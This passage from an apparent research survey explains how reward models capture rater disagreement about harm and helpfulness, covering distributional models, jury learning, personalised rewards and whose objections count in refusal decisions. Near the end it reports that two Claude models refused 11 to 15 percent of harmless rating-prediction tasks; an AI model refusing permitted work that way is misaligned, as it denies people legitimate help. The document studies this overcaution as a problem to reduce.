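The remainder, 1 − *r*², is the proportion of the variance that the model attributes to hidden context. In the ten-rater example, the two mean scores are −0.3 and 0, so their variance is 0.0225. The answer's scores have a variance of 0.21 and the refusal's have a variance of 0, for an average of 0.105. This gives an *r*² of 0.18, so most of the variation depends on who is judging.

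| Training data | *r*², mean-and-variance | *r*², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave their lowest value on the combined data, so the method detected that a variable was missing. The test was easy because that variable was whether raters were looking for good responses or harmful ones. Differences between people who are all judging harm are subtler.

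The *r*² values are useful for comparing datasets, but they don't measure the absolute amount of disagreement. On the harmlessness data, the mean-and-variance version attributes 23% of the variation to hidden context, while the categorical version attributes 47%. An *r*² of 0.53 corresponds to mixed objectives in one column of the table and a single objective in the other. A low value also doesn't show what the hidden context is. Harmlessness scored lower than helpfulness in both versions, which could mean that people disagree more about harm, but careless labelling would also lower the value.

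### Yes-or-no labels have no separate spread

In many harm datasets, raters say only whether a response is harmful. If yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and a share *p* of raters says yes, the variance of the labels is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that correctly predicts that 30% of raters will call a response harmful therefore needs no second output for the spread, because the variance must be 0.21. Using the variance alone would lose information, because it is also 0.21 when 70% of raters call the response harmful.

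With graded labels, however, two responses can have the same average score but different variances. Suppose raters score harm from 0 to 1. If everyone gives one response 0.3, while 30% of raters give another 1 and the rest give it 0, both average 0.3. A point estimate therefore can't distinguish a response that everyone finds slightly distasteful from one that a minority considers seriously dangerous. The variance is 0 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

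If the form offers only yes and no, this difference can disappear from the data. The raters who would have given 0.3 might all answer no, or each might answer yes about three times in ten, depending on mood. In that case the labels look just like those from a population in which 30% always object. The definitions in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on language models that predict how many people prefer each response, make the ambiguity precise. Let *p<sub>h</sub>* be the probability that rater *h* says yes. Then

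$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}_h(p_h) + \mathbb{E}_h[p_h(1-p_h)]$$

The variance term on the right measures how much people disagree with each other, and the expectation after it measures how inconsistent people are with themselves. A dataset with one label per rater can be used to estimate only the sum of the two.

Repeated labels from the same people can separate the two quantities. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that the separation depends on how much more often two different raters disagree than one rater disagrees with their own earlier label. With a 30% objection rate, two random raters give different labels 42% of the time. If the objectors are a fixed group, a rater asked twice never changes their label, and the gap is 42 percentage points. If every rater objects at random 30% of the time, a rater's two labels also differ 42% of the time, and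 the gap is zero. The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's stable views, so it wouldn't hold if raters remembered their earlier answers.

Saravanan and colleagues also show that very different groups of raters can produce the same votes when forced to choose between two responses. In the ten-rater example, 65% of votes went to refusing because three raters thought it safer and seven saw no difference. The result would be the same if 65 in 100 raters were convinced that refusing was safer and the rest were convinced of the opposite, or if nobody had a stable view and everyone leaned slightly towards refusing. No analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell these groups apart, however much data there is. Researchers can find out how many raters are indifferent by letting them answer "no preference", and how many have a lasting preference by repeating questions.

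The right remedy depends on why raters' choices are split. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging away random variation, personalising where lasting disagreement is high, and asking the user or abstaining where many raters have no preference. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous choices picked the right action at close to chance. Only a rule that used both repeated questions and a no-preference option reliably picked the right action in all three cases. They generated all the data from their own model, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show that real raters fit the model. The simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs per question. For a formal guarantee with the same thresholds and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 9,000 repeated pairs even for a single question. Such guarantees are always cautious, but collecting repeats would still be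 practical only for a small calibration set.

### What comparisons reveal about spread

Comparisons can reveal relative spread if a response has enough different opponents. A widely disputed response sometimes beats good opponents and sometimes loses to poor ones. Suppose a response has a mean of 0 and faces two opponents with means of −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the response's own standard deviation is 1, it beats the weaker opponent 76% of the time and the stronger one 24% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, those rates become 62% and 38%.

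Few datasets compare each response with enough others to determine its spread. For *k* responses to one request, there are *k* means and *k* standard deviations, but the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the model only has to find 2*k* − 2 numbers. Each of the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of responses gives one vote share. With two responses, the model has to find two numbers from one share, and with three it has to find four numbers from three shares. Four responses are the fewest that give as many shares as numbers, with six of each. HH-RLHF shows raters two responses at a time, so a model trained on it has to infer the spread from similar responses to other requests.

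The unit of the scale remains unknown even with unlimited comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set this out formally. If every mean and every standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number *c*, the predicted choices stay the same:

$$\frac{c\mu(a) - c\mu(b)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma(a)^2 + c^2\sigma(b)^2}} = \frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}$$

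An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 60% chance of beating a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying all four numbers by ten leaves that chance unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because it assumes a fixed amount of random variation, which sets the scale.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranking of the means. It doesn't change *r*² either, because *c*² cancels. But a rule such as "send every response with a standard deviation above 1 to a human reviewer" has no fixed meaning. In reinforcement learning, multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by ten, which makes the policy favour high-scoring responses much more strongly.

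The solution that Fang and colleagues propose is to add labels that refer to fixed points on the scale. For each response, raters would say whether its quality exceeds a low threshold *t*₁ and a higher threshold *t*₂. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares saying yes. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "at all harmful" and 1 for "seriously harmful". If 84% of raters put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% put it above 0 and 50% put it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

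Fang and colleagues report that models trained this way beat the alternatives on four datasets of divided preferences, both at predicting choices and at improving a chatbot. But their threshold labels are a weak substitute for human ones. They derived both labels for each response from a single quality score, which came from another reward model or a language-model judge. Such labels can fix the unit of the scale, but they don't show whether people disagree about the response. Having several raters sort each response into acceptable, borderline or harmful would record that disagreement.

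When a dataset has several graded ratings per response, a model can learn the spread directly. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compares models that predict the variance with models that predict the full distribution of ratings. In both, predicted variance rose with real variance, but the predictions bunched in the middle of the range, so the models understated the difference between items raters agreed on and items they disputed. Models that predicted the full distribution often ranked items by disagreement more accurately. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on the variance alone can overfit its noise, which is large when each item has only a few ratings.

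### Where raters split in ordinary preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested distributional reward models on real disagreement between people. The researchers obtained and released individual raters' labels for two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters, who could call a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between a rater's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

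The researchers called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had chosen ties or slight preferences. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. One pair could have several causes, so the category percentages add up to more than 100.

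| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
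| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

One safety disagreement was about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said there were none, while the other listed some. The example for "complies against refuses" is a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, which one response declined and the other accepted enthusiastically. The example of a disagreement over ability is a sum written in a jumble of words, digits and symbols, which one response tried to interpret and the other said was impossible to evaluate.

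Raters also disagreed about how to refuse. In MultiPref, disagreements over two refusals were four times as common as disagreements over complying versus refusing. The samples were small, about 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, so a figure of 20% has a standard error of four to six points, but the gap is too big to be chance alone. In one case, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and corrected the premise. The ten-rater example assumes that everyone finds a refusal equally harmless, but MultiPref asked the broader question of which response is better, and there raters' judgments of refusals varied too. A reward model that learned this spread might score an explanation above a flat "I can't help with that", although this would change the style of refusals more than their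 number.

HelpSteer2 is of little use for studying harm, because its raters scored helpfulness and the sample contained no disagreements over safety refusals. Most of the spread in both datasets comes from length, format and taste. A distributional model trained on either would mainly learn which responses divide people on style.

### How well the models detect disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues first checked how ordinary reward models score diverging pairs. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict the average HelpSteer2 score, placed the two responses nearly as far apart when raters had significant preferences in opposite directions (1.34 points) as when they agreed on a winner (1.57 points). When most raters called a tie, the gap was 0.86 points.

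Their alternative is a mean-and-variance model with two changes from the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The first is a correlation ρ between the scores of the two responses, which makes the variance of their difference σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>. Zhang and colleagues set ρ from the share of raters who called the pair a tie. The original formula treats the two scores as independent, but a rater who dislikes one answer about weapons will probably dislike a similar one. Suppose that 30% of raters score answer A at −1 and answer B at −0.9, while the rest score A at 0 and B at 0.1. Everyone prefers B, but the original formula, given the correct means and standard deviations, predicts that only 56% do. To fit the votes, training would have to shrink the standard deviations, and the model would no longer show that raters disagree about such answers.

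The other change is to use the strength of preferences. If the difference between two scores is less than 0.5 in either direction, the model counts it as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. The area under the bell curve in each region is the predicted probability of that label. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the distribution of the raters' labels, so a minority's labels count in proportion to their number.

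This lets the model distinguish a unanimous tie from an even split. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 31% significant preferences on each side. A model that predicts only wins and losses gives 50% for each in both cases. The fixed boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 also set the scale of the scores, much as Fang's thresholds do, because multiplying every score by ten would change the predicted number of ties.

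For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a five-way classifier to predict what share of raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measured how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. If the classifier predicts that 30% of raters will give a 1 and 70% will give a 5, the product is 0.21. If it predicts that everyone will give a 3, the product is zero.

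The table shows each model's accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response that a rater preferred. AUROC measures how well the model detects significantly diverging pairs. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For single-score models, Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of dispute. For mean-and-variance models, they also used the predicted spreads.

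| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Score regression, majority labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Score regression, all labels | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
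| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, new loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new loss detected disputes better than Bradley–Terry did and was no less accurate. Training Bradley–Terry on every rater's label instead of the majority's made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come merely from keeping the minority's labels.

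The detection scores are still modest. An AUROC of 0.615 means the model puts a diverging pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order 38% of the time. Suppose 11% of pairs diverge significantly, as in MultiPref, and the model's scores for diverging and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A filter that wrongly flags 10% of the agreed pairs would then catch only 19% of the diverging ones, and about four in five flagged pairs would be false alarms. Developers could use such a filter to choose pairs for more labelling, but shouldn't rely on it to decide which individual responses people dispute.

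The comparison also slightly favors the new model. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the rule ranks pairs in the wrong direction. On MultiPref, Nemotron's gaps tended to be larger on diverging pairs, so treating a large gap as the sign of a dispute would raise its AUROC from 0.400 to 0.600, nearly matching the distributional model's 0.615 without any predicted spread. Zhang and colleagues used 500 development examples to tune the weight on the spreads, but didn't similarly tune the direction of the rule for the single-score models.

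The original loss had poor accuracy on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but it worked on HH-RLHF, where Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance model matched an ordinary reward model at choosing the more helpful response (68.4% against 68.2%). HH-RLHF is far larger than the other two datasets, and the original loss ignores ties and the strength of preferences, so it may need more comparisons to learn both a mean and a variance for each response.

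Zhang and colleagues also ran their classifier on responses to WildBench, a collection of real users' requests. For 21 of the 50 requests it ranked as most divisive, some chatbots refused and others answered. They don't report how common such splits are among the remaining requests. Even so, the result suggests that a model trained on helpfulness ratings can detect disagreement over whether to refuse. They left training a chatbot with distributional rewards to future work.

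### Several reward functions instead of one distribution

A reward model can also learn several scores for each response, each from a different point of view. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a reward model unrelated to the dataset of that name, combines several bell curves. Each curve comes from a small component attached to the same language model, and another component sets the weight of each curve based on the request. During training, a wide curve moves the predicted probability of each choice towards 50%, and its component learns less from that comparison. Different components came to favour different qualities, such as humour or factual accuracy, although nobody had labelled the comparisons by quality at that stage.

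PRISM made little difference on safety. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its accuracy on safety comparisons was 91.8%, against 90.9% for a single-score model. Its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose much more, from 73.5% to 82.7%. The safety score combines requests that a chatbot should refuse with requests that it should answer, so we can't tell from the small gain whether the model became better at favouring appropriate refusals or at avoiding needless ones. Zhou and colleagues interpret the width of a curve as the model's own uncertainty, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute it to hidden context, even though both models learn it from pairwise choices in much the same way.

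Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, do without bell curves. They train a set of ordinary reward functions and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer an answer to a refusal, functions with 70% of the weight should score the answer higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares:

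$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \mathbf{1}[r_j(a) > r_j(b)] - p(a,b)\right)^2\right]$$

Here *α<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of function *r<sub>j</sub>*, the bold 1 equals one when *r<sub>j</sub>* scores *a* above *b* and zero otherwise, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*.

One function per rater would achieve this perfectly, but that is far too many to be practical. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set is enough for an approximate match, and that the number of functions needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate set one function at a time. They train the first function on soft labels, the observed shares of raters on each side. They then find where the set's votes differ from those shares, train the next function on the differences, and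 readjust all the weights.

Halpern and colleagues tested sets of up to eight functions on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. Sets of two to four already had a lower calibration error than any single function could achieve. This is easier than it sounds, because they count a single function's preference as a unanimous vote. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, a function that also prefers it has an error of 0.3², or 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels could predict 70% and have no error. They defend the stricter count by arguing that a chatbot's behaviour largely follows the order of the scores. The arithmetic of sharpening supports this argument, since training can turn a narrow preference into near-constant behaviour.

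Developers can train a separate policy on each function in the set. The system can then choose a policy at random according to the weights, let users select one, or show several responses together. With random selection, the request in the example would get an answer about 70% of the time and a refusal about 30% of the time, instead of almost always getting the same response. This preserves the minority's view but may handle safety poorly, because a user could ask again until a permissive policy answered. Halpern and colleagues suggest that the assumption of shared values may hold for safety, and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often the safer choice on highly contested issues. They add that relying too heavily on refusals makes a chatbot less useful.

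An individual function in the set might also endorse something that most raters reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set can be well calibrated without including extreme outliers, but the guarantee is loose when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, the average majority is only 63%, so even the best single function disagrees with a randomly chosen rater at least 37% of the time. Under the theorem, a function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best one does, which here means more than 74% of the time.

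The functions also don't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose 30% of raters object to an answer about drugs and 30% object to an answer about weapons. These might be the same cautious people or two entirely different groups. The shares are the same either way, so a calibrated set could contain one function that penalizes both answers or two that each penalize one. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit because they train without rater identities. A developer needs to know who gave each label to find out whether the same people objected to both answers.

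## How does a reward model predict what one particular rater would say?

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can train a rater-conditioned reward model, which takes a rater's identity, traits or past choices as input and predicts that person's judgment. The developer must then choose whose predicted objections count, which otherwise depends on who happened to label the data. The early designs classified social media posts, but a reward model can use the same structure to score chatbot responses.

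### A separate output for each rater

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained BERT, a small language model, to predict each rater's hate speech labels separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, and about three of the 18 raters had labelled each post. A main network shared across raters turns a post into a list of numbers. A small final layer for each rater then turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's verdict, and training adjusts this layer only on posts the rater labelled. The overall verdict is the majority of the 18 predictions.

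This system predicted majority verdicts slightly better than a model trained on the majority labels. Its F1 score was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for the other model. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged. Davani and colleagues point out that majority labels can be inconsistent, because two posts with the same phrase can get opposite labels if different raters judge them.

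The two models gave different verdicts on 1,945 posts. The model with separate outputs wrongly flagged about 890 fewer posts than the majority-trained model but missed about 290 more hateful ones. Most of the avoided false alarms were posts containing specific words, such as slurs or the names of social groups. Flagging a post for such a word resembles refusing a harmless question because it mentions killing. But the majority-trained model also flagged more posts overall, so a higher cutoff might have avoided some of these false alarms.

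Giving each rater a separate output requires many labels from each one. The Gab raters averaged about 4,800 each. On a second dataset, in which 82 raters had marked emotions in Reddit posts, the design beat training on the majority label for only two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, though the two models' scores still largely overlapped. A developer with fewer labels could give one output to each cluster of like-minded raters, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does, clustering raters by how much they agree with each other. Neither version can predict the verdict of someone who has never labelled anything.

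### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used far fewer labels per person. Five raters scored each of the 107,620 social media comments in its dataset from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most of the 17,280 raters scored only 20 comments.

The model represents each comment, each rater and each of the rater's traits as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns during training. The traits include gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. A network then combines the embeddings to predict the rater's score. Trait embeddings let the model use labels from similar raters when a rater has labelled few comments, while the rater's own embedding captures how that rater differs from similar ones. Film recommendation systems work similarly, except that a film usually has some ratings already and a new comment has none.

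The developer first specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description from the dataset's raters. It predicts every juror's score, averages the scores within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict. Gordon and colleagues count a comment as toxic if this median is at least 1, the score for "slightly toxic".

Suppose 30% of a large pool of raters would call an answer harmful, the same share as among the ten raters. In the median jury of 12, four jurors call the answer harmful, and in about 4% of juries more than six do. The developer can see from the spread across juries how much the verdict depends on which people were drawn. Taking the median limits the effect of mispredicting a few jurors, but not of making the same mistake about most of them.

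Averaging graded scores can let a strongly opposed minority outweigh the majority. If three jurors score a comment 4 and the other nine score it 0, the average is 1, which is enough for the comment to count as toxic. If the same three jurors score it 1, the average is 0.25 and it doesn't. A majority vote would clear the comment in both cases.

Jury learning predicted individual raters' scores with an average error of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for every rater. A version of the jury model that used only the raters' traits had an error of 0.81, so traits alone account for only about a third of the improvement. This fits the PluriHarms finding that demographics are weak predictors of an individual's harm judgments. The classifier's error also varied more by group. It was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters,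 compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the jury model.

Gordon and colleagues took 550 comments that ten people had scored and compared the predicted average of those ten people's scores with the actual average. The error was 0.27, while the standard classifier's error on average scores was 0.41.

They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed 16 of the responses. Compared with the original data, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46% of the time when the verdict was reversed, against 37% when it stayed the same.

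The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors. The comparison changed the model as well as the jury, and a more accurate model would have reversed some verdicts even with the original mix of raters. Running the jury model with each mix would separate the two effects. Gordon and colleagues also don't say how many comments went from toxic to acceptable, though six of the moderators expected their juries to flag more comments.

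### Predicting a new person from a few choices

A chatbot's users mostly didn't label its training data, so a developer who wants to predict a user's judgment has to infer it from a few examples. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained two networks together for this purpose. The first, the encoder, reads several of a person's past choices between responses and produces a short list of numbers *z*, a code for that person's preferences. The second is a reward model that takes *z* along with the response. The encoder gives a bell curve for each number in the code instead of a fixed value, so it can express uncertainty about the person. Training maximises

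$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{past choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

where *q* is the encoder's distribution for this person and *p* is a default distribution for someone about whom nothing is known. The first term favours codes that predict the person's other choices. The second keeps the code close to the default unless the choices justify moving it.

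Poddar and colleagues tested the method on artificial users because no large dataset recorded the choices of people with clearly different preferences. In one test, one user always preferred the more helpful response and another always preferred the more honest one. After seeing two to eight of a user's choices, the model predicted further choices with 75% accuracy. Ordinary and distributional reward models both scored about 50%, but they could hardly have done better because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. With four kinds of user, the method's accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 53% for both alternatives. The method still beat both alternatives when a quarter of the user's example choices were wrong, which is encouraging because raters can be inconsistent.

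Comparisons don't fix the scale of the scores, so one person's scores could be much larger than everyone else's and dominate any average. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing each score with the average probability that the person would prefer the response to others in the data. This probability always lies between 0 and 1.

A simpler design from 2025 drops the encoder. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe each response by a list of features φ that the model learns from many people's choices. Each person *h* has a weight for every feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

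$$r_h(x, y) = \sum_{i} w_{h,i}\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the request and *y* is the response. Suppose an answer about lock-picking scores 1 on practical usefulness and 0.5 on risk, while a refusal scores 0 on both. A rater who weights usefulness at 1 and risk at −1 gives the answer a reward of 0.5 and prefers it to the refusal. A rater who instead weights risk at −4 gives the answer −1 and prefers the refusal. To adapt to a new rater, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression.

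With ten comparisons from each new user, the method predicted artificial users' choices about 70% of the time. Adapting an ordinary reward model in the same way gave no improvement, because it had learned its features without information about who made each choice. Most tests used invented preferences, such as liking or disliking adverbs. In a further test, existing reward models supplied the choices in place of users, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

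Barreto and colleagues also worked out how to spend a labelling budget. With *m* raters who each give *n* labels, the largest part of their bound on the gap between training error and real error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where *V*<sub>within</sub> is the variance of the model's errors on one rater's labels and *V*<sub>between</sub> is the variance in average error from rater to rater. More labels per rater shrink only the first term. If the two variances are equal, a budget of 10,000 labels gives a bound about seven times smaller when 10,000 people give one label each than when 100 people give 100 each. In practice, each rater has to give more than one label, since a single choice can't determine a person's weights. The result still suggests that harm datasets would gain more from new raters than from extra labels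 by the same ones.

The raters in the training data also have to differ in how they weigh features such as usefulness and risk. If they all weighed the two in the same ratio, no model could learn them as separate features. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when users differ enough for a shared set of features to identify each person's preferred response.

Tests on real people are rare and small. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses nearly the same design and tested it on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, then chose between an ordinary GPT-4o response and one adapted to them. They preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The test measured general preferences, so it doesn't show that 15 comparisons are enough to learn what someone considers harmful.

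Research in 2026 has focused on adapting to individual raters with less data and on harder tests. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains reward models to adapt quickly to people they haven't seen, using about six conversations per person in one dataset and 50 comparisons per person in another. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares six methods that learn a user's preferences from labelled choices, including one that writes a description of the user and gives it to a language model acting as judge. The comparison covers only one of the paper's task families, because the others had no labelled choices for the users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs responses of equal general quality that differ only in how well they suit a specific user, and finds that leading reward models did poorly at telling them apart.

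### How well do models predict one person's harm ratings?

Li and colleagues tested this on the PluriHarms ratings. They gave each model 100 prompts with harm ratings and had it predict how a given person would rate the other 50. The example ratings were either that person's own or the average across all raters. The table shows the average error for individual people, in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

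| Model and method | Given the person's own ratings | Given average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, examples in the prompt | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1, examples in the prompt | 19.6 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples in the prompt | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, examples in the prompt | 20.1 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4.1, written summary of values | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| SafetyAnalyst, refitted weights | 31.1 | 36.1 |

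SafetyAnalyst is a specialised safety model that lists a request's possible harms and benefits and then weighs them. Every method did better with the person's own ratings. Average ratings hardly helped, since GPT-4.1 had an error of 26.3 without seeing any. Summarising a person's values in words lost information that the examples contained.

WildGuard, a widely used safety classifier, had an error of 36.4 when Li and colleagues used its predicted probability of harm and 40.3 when they used its yes-or-no verdict. Random guessing had an error of 38.6. A verdict of 0 or 100 is always 50 points away from a rating of 50, and the dataset deliberately includes many prompts near the middle of the scale, so the verdict's higher error doesn't mean that WildGuard classifies prompts worse than chance.

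Among the general models, Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9% of the prediction tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3%, although they only had to predict how a person would rate a prompt. This research is meant to help reduce such refusals. All the models in this test have newer successors, which may predict better and refuse less.

Barreto and colleagues found that two older language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's choices. But their artificial users had arbitrary tastes, whereas a language model has already learned a good deal about how opinions on drugs or weapons tend to go together. Li and colleagues found that a person's own ratings worked better than average ratings, even with ten or 20 examples. With so few examples, choosing the ones most similar to the prompt helped.

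An error of 20 points is still large for deciding what to refuse. If a system refuses whenever a person's predicted rating exceeds 50, it will refuse a request predicted at 60 that the person might easily have rated 40. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to give high or low numbers. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed adjustment for each rater made toxicity predictions far more accurate, and the PluriHarms benchmark has no such baseline. If a person's habit of giving high numbers raises the harm scores of answers and refusals equally, correcting for it will change which requests cross a fixed cutoff but not which response ranks higher.

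The amount of data that each method used per person varies enormously.

| Method | Judgments per person |
|---|---|
| Separate output per rater | more than 1,000 for clear gains |
| Jury learning | 20 or more |
| Variational preference learning | 2–8 |
| Reward features | 10–30 |
| Reward factorization | 15 |
| Examples in the prompt (PluriHarms) | 10–100 |

The numbers for variational preference learning and reward features come from simulated users with clear-cut preferences, so real people would probably need to make more choices. Those two methods and reward factorization also rely on a model already trained on many other users' choices.

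### Whose objections should count?

Predicting every rater's judgment doesn't determine what the chatbot should do when the predictions differ. In the ten-rater example, three people call the answer harmful. Suppose three of the ten belong to a group the answer might harm, and two of those three object, while two of the other seven are experts on the subject and neither objects. The answer's helpfulness is 0.5, the harm weight is 1, and the refusal scores 0.

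| Whose verdicts count | Objection rate used | Answer's total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, equally | 0.30 | 0.20 | Answer |
| The three affected people | 0.67 | −0.17 | Refusal |
| The two experts | 0 | 0.50 | Answer |
| Any single objector | 1 | −0.50 | Refusal |
| A jury with half its seats for affected people | 0.40 | 0.10 | Answer |

The last row splits the weight equally between the three affected people and the other seven, one of whom objects. Gordon and colleagues also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If each seat in a jury of 12 counts at its group's average objection rate, the verdict changes to refusal only when affected people hold at least nine seats. A developer can then see that the decision to answer would stay the same even after a fairly large change in the jury.

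A representative sample is the easiest choice to defend in public, because no group gets special treatment. But a small group's objections barely affect the result, even when that group bears most of the harm. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how datasets get their labels, argues that majority voting silences minorities on subjects like toxicity and typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Averaging keeps minority raters' verdicts, but weights them in proportion to the group's size.

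Giving affected people more say makes use of what they know. Gordon and colleagues give the example of LGBTQ+ people, who may recognise transphobic comments that others miss. Ten of the 16 moderators gave priority to groups targeted in the sample comments. But it is harder to tell who is affected by a refusal. Answering a question about the safe dose of an illegal drug might encourage some people to take it, but others will take it anyway and could die without the information. A panel chosen only from people whom an answer might hurt will favour refusing. A social media panel can similarly leave out people whose posts are wrongly removed, but a chatbot's refusal always clearly disadvantages the person who asked.

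Experts are best placed to judge consequences, such as whether a chemistry answer adds anything to a textbook, but they have no special authority on whether a joke is too cruel to write. The mental health evaluation described earlier found that experts also disagree among themselves. Gordon and colleagues suggest that when doctors disagree about a scan, their opinions should be weighted by their training, which works because the scan has a right answer.

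Letting any single rater veto a response makes sense only when a mistake would be catastrophic. Rater-conditioned models make this rule much stricter because they can predict the verdict of every rater in the dataset, not just the few who saw a given response.

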